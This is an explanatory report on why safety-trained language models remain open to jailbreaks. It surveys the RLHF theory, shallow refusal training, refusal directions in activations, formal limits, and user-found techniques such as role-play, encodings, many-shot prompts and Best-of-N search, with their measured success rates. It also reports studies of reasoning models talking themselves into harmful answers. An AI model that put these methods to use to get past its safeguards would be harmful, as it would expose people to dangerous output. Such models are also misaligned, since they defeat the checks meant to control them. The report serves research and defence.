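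Trusted raters can catch some of what these filters miss, but they are expensive. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each example. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more. At a dollar per judgement, checking a million ratings this way would cost $3 million. Developers can check a sample instead, but they may then miss a small attack on a rare topic. They also learn less about what their users want as they rely more on paid raters. Developers could ignore user ratings in any conversation that touches on safety, but they would then lose complaints about mistaken refusals.

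Bursztein also recommends comparing each new version with the previous one on the same traffic, and blocking the release of any version that fails a carefully chosen set of test cases. This discards no ratings, but it slows down releases and catches only the problems that the tests cover. The models that Rando and Tramèr corrupted still gave safe answers to prompts without the secret word, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor. A developer that discovers an attack after release can restore the old version, but this also undoes whatever the update learned from honest users. To keep those improvements, the developer has to identify the bad data and retrain.

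### Has anyone done this to a commercial chatbot?

Attackers have tried to corrupt a commercial system through its feedback. Bursztein reports at least four large-scale attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He doesn't report that any succeeded. For chatbots, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which hostile users weakened a commercial model's refusals by corrupting its training data. This is only modestly reassuring, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary training error and developers seldom publish what they find in their feedback data.

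The laboratory results probably overstate the risk that hostile users could weaken refusals in the leading chatbots. The experiments used small models, gave the attacker a large share of the data, and had no filters. Commercial developers also train on paid comparisons, model-written feedback and separate safety rewards, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate these companies' safeguards. Someone who only wants a forbidden answer has little reason to corrupt the training data when a jailbreak might provide the answer the same day.

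A narrower attack seems more plausible, such as one that makes a coding assistant favour an insecure setting or a chatbot repeat a false claim about an obscure company. It needs to change very little of the model's behaviour, and few honest ratings would counteract it. Unlike a jailbreak, it would also give the bad answer to people who never asked for it.

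## Why can blocked behaviour still be reached?

A jailbreak doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only bring out answers the model could already give. Many harmful answers remain possible after safety training because the RLHF objective makes them rarer without removing them, and the way developers train in practice leaves further gaps.

### What the training objective leaves behind

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective has an exact best solution. The quantity to maximise, reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model π₀, is the sum over all answers y of

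π(y) · [r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. Taking the derivative with respect to π(y) shows that this happens only when r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. The factor can be tiny, but it is zero only if the reward is minus infinity, and reward models give finite scores. Any answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability.

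When comparing just two answers, Z cancels out. The odds of a harmful answer against a refusal become

new odds = old odds · e^(−gap/β)

where the gap is how much higher the refusal scores. Take β = 1 and a gap of 6, so that training multiplies the odds by about 0.0025. If the starting model gave one harmful answer for every four refusals, the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0006. The trained model then gives the harmful answer 0.06% of the time, or about once in 1,600 attempts.

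If the user adds context that makes the starting model a thousand times as likely to answer as to refuse, the same gap of 6 leaves odds of about 2.5 to 1, and the trained model gives the harmful answer 71% of the time. The context changes the starting model's odds without changing the reward or the training.

Lowering β to 0.5 would reduce the harmful answer's probability in the second case from 71% to 0.6%. But β applies to every prompt, so lowering it also gives the model more room to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

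Su and colleagues argue that the divergence term keeps harmful answers available. To test this, they changed the reference for harmful prompts only, comparing the model in training with what π₀ would answer to a safer version of the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate across ten attacks and the same requests with no attack fell from 42% to 37%. This suggests that the divergence term contributes to the problem, but most of the successful attacks still worked.

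The formula describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach. It treats each prompt separately and assumes training has found the exact optimum. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the developer chooses which prompts to include. The formula gives no guarantee for prompts unlike these, where refusal depends on how well the model generalises. The example also assumes the reward gap stays at 6 when the context changes, which requires a reward model that detects the harm in both cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which works out the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, also relies on an ideal reward model.

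Other simplifications make the example look worse than a real service might be. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals can lower the odds of a blocked answer before reinforcement learning begins. Many services also discard the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer with a probability of 0.06% may never appear at the usual settings.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the most influential account of why safety training fails. It proposes two causes, which correspond roughly to the two parts of the odds formula.

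Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. For example, the user can give harmless-looking formatting instructions that leave no natural place for a refusal. In the formula, this raises the starting odds. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the RLHF objective itself, because the divergence term makes the model trade safety against staying close to its earlier behaviour.

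The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because safety training is much smaller in scale than pretraining and covers far fewer kinds of input. A model learns rare languages, ciphers and file formats from its pretraining data, so it can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. In the formula, the gap that training instilled is smaller for such requests. If the starting odds of the harmful answer are 1 to 4 and a disguise cuts the gap from 6 to 1, the probability of that answer rises from 0.06% to 8%.

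Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models in spring 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When they sent the requests without disguise, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none.

One test of competing objectives told the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when it was told to begin with a neutral greeting, so the content of the instruction mattered. The agreeable opening never worked on Claude. Telling the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal worked 25% of the time on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude, while reversing that instruction worked on neither.

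To test mismatched generalisation, researchers wrote the requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and asked for the answer in the same encoding. This worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. It worked on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because that weaker model couldn't make sense of the encoded text.

Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix either problem, because a larger model trained on the same objective still has competing goals and gains new abilities that safety training must cover. Combining simple attacks made them much stronger. The best combination worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and at least one of 28 attacks worked for each request on each model.

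Claude refused every harmful request that came with a role-play story, but it also refused a harmless one presented the same way. It may have learned to react to the story rather than to the request.

The evidence that the attacks worked is strong, but the evidence for why they worked is weaker. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate. They couldn't inspect either company's training data, and they describe their support for the two causes as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and said researchers didn't sufficiently understand why safeguards fail against certain attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine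 several techniques.

In the encoding test with GPT-4, encoding both the request and the answer worked on 34% of requests, while encoding only the request worked on 9% and encoding only the answer worked on 6%. Wei and colleagues infer that the words a model has already written help determine whether it refuses.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore the probability that the answer opens without a refusal, multiplied by the probability that an answer with that kind of opening turns harmful. In a hypothetical example, safety training cuts the first probability from 80% to 0.1% but leaves the second at 90%. The total falls from 72% to 0.09%, which would look very good in a test with plain requests. But a user who gets the model to start its answer without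 refusing still gets a harmful answer 90% of the time.

Real models can behave much like this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the problem, which they call shallow safety alignment, in Llama 2 and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. On a set of 330 harmful requests, each chat model began more than 96% of its answers with the same one or two stock refusal phrases.

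The researchers then tested the pretrained versions, which had no safety training, by starting each response with the first words of a refusal. With the most effective wording, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The models' pretraining data included enough human text for them to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its apparent effect just by making a few opening words more likely.

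Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of models token by token as they processed harmful answers. The two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers also supplied the chat models with the beginning of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Anyone who runs an open model can supply the start of its answer, and at the time Anthropic also let users of one of its interfaces do this with Claude.

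At the true optimum given by the ideal formula, the reward would affect the rest of the answer as well as its opening, so the formula doesn't predict this weakness. Suppose an answer starts badly, and the reward model scores a change of course 6 points above carrying on. With β = 1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of changing course by about 400. Real training falls short of this optimum because it seldom includes answers that start badly. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers produced by the model being trained. Once that model nearly always opens with a refusal, training has little chance to teach it how to recover from a bad opening.

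Shallow training helps explain several otherwise unrelated attacks. Some automated jailbreak searches look for text that makes the model likely to open with agreement, after which it continues the answer itself. Repeatedly sampling answers at unusual settings works if one of them happens not to open with the stock refusal. Fine-tuning can undo the training quickly because it only has to change the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

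Qi and colleagues studied small open models from 2023 and 2024, and found that training on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals made the models more robust. *ShallowDefend* (2026) states that safety training in current models is still shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this and does not show that the leading commercial models of 2026 share the weakness. It does show that shallowness can be avoided by training a model to assess the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training across that assessment instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens.

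### Recognising harm without refusing

Other researchers have looked inside the network for patterns linked to refusal. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in these numbers that goes with some behaviour. One way to find the direction for refusal is to subtract the average activations when the model complies from the average when it refuses.

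In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. Erasing that direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Someone with the weights can therefore turn off refusals without retraining the model. Users without the weights can't edit activations directly, but the wording of their prompts can affect those activations. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, cite earlier analyses in which successful jailbreaks weakened the signals associated with refusal.

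*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. If that finding is right, a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

Yong and Bach found that blocked behaviour could still be reached in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which developers had made by training safety-trained models further on harmless material such as mathematics and code. When sent 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5%, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, but it was the same for both groups.

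In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model had justified answering in its own reasoning. It might assume, for example, that someone who asked how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

In one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, activations already leaned strongly towards compliance by the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the model it came from, they leaned towards refusal. As the reasoning model wrote its excuses, its internal measure of the request's harmfulness fell. Raising that measure again could restore the refusal, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

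These results weaken the idea that jailbreaks work mainly by hiding harm from the model. The opening words of a response also matter less, since a reasoning model can acknowledge the problem at length before deciding to comply. However, the weakness isn't inherent in reasoning. Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised one model's refusal rate to over 95%. Developers may avoid much of the problem by keeping safety data in every stage of training.

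Chen and colleagues give a mathematical account of the same separation. A model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and they consider smooth changes to these numbers. A *refusal-escape direction* is a small change to the input that moves the model from refusing towards answering without altering its representation of how harmful the request is. To calculate one, they take the direction of change that most affects refusal, remove any part that also affects the representation of harm, and keep what remains.

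Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is 2h + 0.5s, where h measures how harmful the request seems and s measures some aspect of its style. An attacker who lowers s by 8 reduces this tendency by 4, as much as lowering h by 2 would, even though h hasn't changed. Only a coefficient of exactly zero on s would rule this out.

Real models have many thousands of such features. Chen and colleagues prove that the escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some contributions come from steps that rescale the activations or carry them past a layer. Another comes from a final mismatch between what the model treats as harmful and what makes it refuse. These contributions disappear only under exact mathematical conditions. Otherwise, the network's more flexible parts must cancel them while still producing ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that removing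 every escape direction involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

They call the trade-off conditional because it assumes that only certain directions of change affect the model's reading of harm near a given input, and that the network behaves smoothly there. In practice, users type whole tokens and can't adjust the underlying numbers by arbitrary amounts, so an escape direction may exist that no text can follow. Still, in their experiments, the shift from refusing to answering in successful jailbreaks largely aligned with the final mismatch. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

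### Is there always a prompt that works?

The best-known proof that safety training has limits comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score each sentence for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions:

- The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. The weight α can be tiny but not zero.
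- The bad component has an average score of γ or lower after any prompt, where γ is a negative number.
- The components remain distinguishable. In text sampled from the bad component, each new sentence favours that component over the good one by more than d on average, measured in natural log-odds, however long the text already is.

Their theorem then says that for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

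(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

In the proof, the prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text. Before the prompt, the odds of the bad component are α to 1 − α. Each sentence sampled from it multiplies those odds by e^d on average, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Since this is an average, at least one sequence of sentences must raise the odds at least that much. After enough sentences, the bad component dominates, however small its initial weight, and the model continues as that component would.

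For example, if α is one in a million, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 8.8, so nine sentences are enough. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, the formula gives 12.2. The attacker needs only three or four more sentences because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs a longer prompt, and the extra length is roughly proportional to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. The developer can also generate n answers and show the user only the best-behaved one. This adds ln(n)/d sentences to the prompt the attacker needs, or about three and a half for a thousand answers in the example.

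The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it. Its formula measures the prompt's length rather than the work of searching for it, and there are far too many possible nine-sentence prompts to try them all. The proof avoids this search by sampling from the bad component, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge attackers can't access in practice.

Researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave disagreeably and sampled prompts from it. A few sentences from the copy made the ordinary chat model disagreeable too, and a default system prompt delayed this by only about one sentence. The attack can therefore be easy for someone who has the weights, but an outsider usually can't make such a copy when the developer keeps the weights private.

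These experiments also didn't test the most serious kinds of misuse. They tested disagreeable statements and anti-immigration views, and scored behaviour one sentence at a time. Dangerous technical instructions have to be correct over many sentences, and a model may comply with a request for them without having the knowledge to get them right. The theorem shows that a prompt can bring out behaviour that the bad component contains, but a prompt can't supply knowledge that the component lacks.

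The theorem also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model. Choosing the best of n answers comes closest, but it still has to show the user one of them. A safety classifier can block all the answers, or stop the prompt before it reaches the model. The prompts in the proof might be easy to catch. They work because they are much more typical of the bad component than of the good one, and a classifier could look for that difference. An attacker would then need a prompt that affects the model without triggering the classifier, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

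RLHF may make some attacks easier. Wolf and colleagues estimated d to be about five times as large for the chat model as for its pretrained version. Training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that fewer sentences are needed to bring it out. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, and they tested it on only two behaviours in one family of models.

Su and colleagues prove that jailbreaks can't be ruled out, without assuming a separate bad component. They call a prompt about a harmful concept a jailbreak if the model's harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p. With p = 1%, an attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get one harmful answer. They assume that an attacker can shift the answers' probabilities by up to a fixed distance by rewording the query. From this, they derive a minimum chance that the attacker succeeds against a model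 drawn at random from those that training might produce.

An attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer rises when they can shift the probabilities further, or when there are more harmful answers relative to safe ones. Su and colleagues expect harmful answers to far outnumber safe ones, because there are many ways to write the same harmful instructions and developers can only collect so many examples of safe answers. A longer list of safe answers would help in their framework, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' framework the chance depends on the weight of the bad component and how distinct it is.

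Both proofs assume that the attacker can already do the hardest part. Wolf and colleagues assume access to the bad component, while Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can find queries that shift the probabilities far enough. Su and colleagues suggest that the size of this shift could reflect the attacker's computing budget, but they don't work out how much computing a given shift would take. Neither theorem shows how much time or money an attacker would need to jailbreak a particular model, or how many of their accounts would be suspended along the way.

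## How do users find prompts that get past the training?

Users find jailbreaks by trial and error. They send a request, read the reply, keep whatever brought the model closer to answering, and try again. Many who succeed share their prompts, so others can start from those.

### Where people look

*Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaking, describes several broad classes of technique. In role-play and other kinds of reframing, the user presents a forbidden request as part of a story or a professional task. This exploits competing objectives, because the model cannot both follow the user's set-up and refuse. Users can also disguise a request, for example with a code, odd spelling or another language. This exploits mismatched generalisation, because a model can often read forms that its safety training never covered.

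In gradual escalation, a user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. Models tend to continue in keeping with the conversation so far, so the earlier turns make an answer to the forbidden question more likely. Microsoft described one version in 2024 and, according to Kumari, said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

Long-context attacks fill a prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* explains that giving models more examples improves their performance on harmless tasks in much the same way. Removing the weakness without damaging this useful ability may therefore be difficult.

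In automated search, another model writes the prompts and revises them after reading the replies. It can exploit any of these weaknesses, as well as the small chance of a harmful answer that remains after training. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested this method on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the attacker was a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to write them. The attacker had up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations, which covered five harmful tasks, including a phishing email and a fake academic abstract.

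Four of the conversations succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second, after the attacking model presented the request differently. In the other conversations, the replies mostly settled into refusals by the later rounds, as Wolf and colleagues' theory would suggest. With one conversation for each task and model, the experiment is far too small to rank the models, but it suggests that persistence within a single conversation doesn't always help.

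### From DAN to organised contests

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now", which had ChatGPT play a character without rules. The study *Do Anything Now* collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, posted by 803 accounts. About 79% of these accounts shared a jailbreak only once. 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 over 250 days. The study also grouped similarly worded prompts into 131 clusters, which it calls "jailbreak communities".

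Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. People on Discord had explicitly asked others not to post these prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, since a published jailbreak shows the developer what to fix.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%, so even a partly blocked prompt was a good starting point for finding a new one.

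Professional testers also begin with attacks that others have found. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, describes a team at the UK AI Security Institute that looks for universal jailbreaks and reports them to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew.

Contests pay large numbers of people to search for these prompts at the same time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held on Gray Swan AI's platform from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The models worked as agents that could act through simulated tools. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule to break. An automated judge gave participants feedback in real time, and they could appeal its verdicts to experts from the British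 and American AI safety institutes.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The published success rate of 12.7% is higher because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the contest targeted.

The 12.7% figure also combines two kinds of attack. Direct attacks, which the participant typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in outside material that the agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded 27.1% of the time. Only the direct attacks test how well a model resists its own user, and some of those tested whether an agent would follow the rules of a particular job rather than whether it would refuse something harmful in general.

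### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of working and that the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the earlier example, training cut the chance of a harmful answer to 0.06%, so p = 0.0006. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 45% chance of success, and one who makes 5,000 has a 95% chance. The same model would look almost perfect in a test that sent each request once.

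In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program that made small random changes to the text of a harmful request, such as altering its capitalisation, and sent one version after another until it got a harmful answer or reached 10,000 attempts. It succeeded on 89% of 159 requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. With only 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 50% and 41%, respectively.

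In tests of 500 attempts on three leading models, the random changes raised the success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times that of sending the same text repeatedly. But the search didn't usually produce a reliable jailbreak, as successful text prompts worked only about 30% of the time when the researchers sent them again.

The formula can be badly wrong when p varies between requests. In a hypothetical example, p is 1% for half the requests and 0.01% for the other half, for an average of 0.505%. With that average, the formula predicts success on 99% of requests after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 55%, because nearly all the easy requests succeed but only about 10% of the hard ones do.

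Attempts at the same request may not be independent either. If a user thinks a technique is equally likely to have a 10% or a 0.1% chance of working per attempt, the first attempt has about a 5% chance of success. After 20 failures, the technique is eight times as likely to have the 0.1% chance as the 10% chance, and the next attempt has only a 1.2% chance of success.

If a service always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in its main tests, so almost every attempt produced a new answer. Different answers can still share a cause of failure, so passing this check doesn't prove that the attempts were independent.

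### How far the power laws hold

Hughes and colleagues found that the share of requests with at least one success, S, rose with the number of attempts roughly as

−ln(S) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in N divides −ln(S) by the same factor. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

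Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* how such a power law can arise from differences between requests. They assumed that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail is then proportional to N^(−α), where a smaller α means that more requests have a p close to 0.

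If α is 0.4 and half the requests have failed on all of their first 100 attempts, about 20% will still have failed after 1,000 attempts and 8% after 10,000. If every request had the same p, only 0.1% would still have failed after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested their method with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The error was 12 points when they estimated p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, separately for each request and used the formula for independent attempts. That approach sets p to zero for any request with no successes, which implies that the attack will never succeed. But a request with a true p of 0.3% has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 5% chance of none in 1,000.

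The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes had a lower success rate than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only approximate. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. The exponent then grows slowly with N, so a power law fitted to few attempts will underestimate the success of a very large number. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did come out too low for the models that turned out easiest to break. Biroli used up to 100 attempts to predict results at 10,000, but tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests also added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt, which users of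 a closed service can't do.

Another power law describes the length of a single prompt instead of the number of attempts. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, varied the number of invented examples, n, in a long-context attack. The average of −ln(P), where P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, followed

C · n^(−s) + K

Here C reflects how unlikely the answer is with few examples, s is how quickly the model learns from more of them, and K is a floor. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Safety training raised C but left s almost unchanged, so the attack needed a longer prompt but was still possible. If s is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples.

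The power law still allows for defences that work outside the training. When Anil and colleagues put warning text before and after the prompt, the success rate of one attack fell from 61% to 2%, though they didn't test whether the warning made the model less useful. In Hughes and colleagues' later test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prompt with 100 examples worked on only 6.3% of requests by itself. But adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

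### What searchers learn from refusals

The Best-of-N program uses only the fact that an answer failed, but a person can also learn from how it failed. Owiredu-Ashley judged answers on a scale that runs from a flat refusal, to a refusal that offers alternatives, to a general answer without usable details, to full compliance. A user who gets a general answer after a flat refusal has some evidence of getting closer to a prompt that works. A developer could reveal less by making every refusal identical, but honest users would then have less idea why the model refused or how to ask for something acceptable.

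Even a simple record of which attempts worked is useful to an attacker. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests attackers who choose from a list of known techniques.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* compared attackers that picked techniques at random with attackers that used bandit algorithms, which favour the options that have worked best so far but still try the rest. When only the ten weakest techniques were available, three of the bandit algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 models, compared with about 20% for random choice. A user can therefore gain a lot just by choosing well among other people's techniques.

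Researchers can also turn what people learn into software. *Don't Listen To Me* describes a user study of 92 participants with varied expertise and a prototype, based on the results, that writes jailbreaks automatically.

### Why a jailbreak for one model can work on another

After the 2025 contest, the organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work best on other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

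Jailbreaks probably transfer between models partly because developers train on similar text and teach refusals with similar methods, which leaves similar gaps. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by how many attempts each one took on each model. The rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order. It was only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. An unusual defence may therefore make jailbreaks found on other models less useful, although Best-of-N still succeeded on 52% of requests with that model.

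Transfer also lets an attacker practise on an open model, where no developer is watching, before trying the real target. The attack generator that Feng and colleagues tested was trained against Llama 3 8B. After 1,000 attempts per request, it had succeeded on every request against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and on 75% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, according to the same judge.

### What limits the search

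In 2024, 100 Best-of-N attempts on GPT-4o cost $9. The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, but each further attempt is less likely to succeed because the remaining requests are harder. With a power-law exponent (α) of 0.4, halving the share of requests for which no attempt has worked takes about 5.7 times as many attempts.

Developers can also slow the search by limiting how often each account can send requests. At 100 attempts a day, 5,000 attempts would take 50 days. Suspending accounts can have a larger effect. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of working and a separate probability q of getting the account suspended. The user succeeds before losing the account with probability

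p / (p + q)

If each attempt has a 0.06% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of getting the account suspended, the user has a 5.7% chance of succeeding before suspension and would need about 18 accounts on average. But someone who copies a jailbreak that works 30% of the time would succeed before suspension 97% of the time. Suspensions are therefore much better at stopping people from finding jailbreaks than at stopping them from using ones that others have found. Outsiders can't easily estimate the real chance of suspension, and it may be lower for well-disguised requests.

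The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has a new framework for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Kumari reports that the framework separately scores how easy a jailbreak is to find and how easy it is to use. It also scores what the jailbreak makes the model able to do and how broad that ability is.

Finally, the user has to recognise a correct answer. If 0.06% of attempts produce correct instructions and 0.3% produce instructions that are convincing but wrong, only one in six apparent successes is real. A user who knows enough to tell them apart might not need the instructions. Recognising a correct answer is less of a problem for code, which a user can often test by running it, than for a chemical procedure, which may be expensive or dangerous to test.

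An automated search stops too early if it counts a useless answer as a success. Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success by hand, though they counted even incomplete answers if the answers contained relevant information. When Feng and colleagues tested random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 98% according to one automated judge and 88% according to another.

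## How hard are the leading models to jailbreak in 2026?

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough to find a reusable jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5, but that it found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports that British government experts had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing so far. How hard a model is to jailbreak depends on who attacks it, how they measure the effort, and whether they face the trained model alone or the whole service.

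### What each measure leaves out

An attack success rate at a fixed number of attempts counts all successes within the limit equally. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One writes it on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), the limits also often differ between attacks, because many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings.

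*TRACE* (2026) combines effort and success by defining the expected cost of a successful jailbreak as

average effort per request / success rate

An attack that makes 10 attempts per request and succeeds on 5% of requests needs an average of 200 attempts per success, while one that makes 100 attempts per request and succeeds on 40% needs 250. The attack with the lower success rate is therefore more efficient for someone who wants harmful answers of any kind, though someone who needs one particular answer may do better with the other.

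Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the effort of an attack in arithmetic operations rather than attempts, because some attacks need far more computing per attempt than others. They count the operations performed by the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. This follows the practice in computer security of rating a system by the effort needed to break it. They tested Tülu 3 8B, a small open model available from each stage of its training, on 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average number of operations per request, in trillions, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

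| Latest stage of training | Fixed templates | Rewriting by another model | Search using the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Preference training (DPO) | 41 | 80 | 521 |
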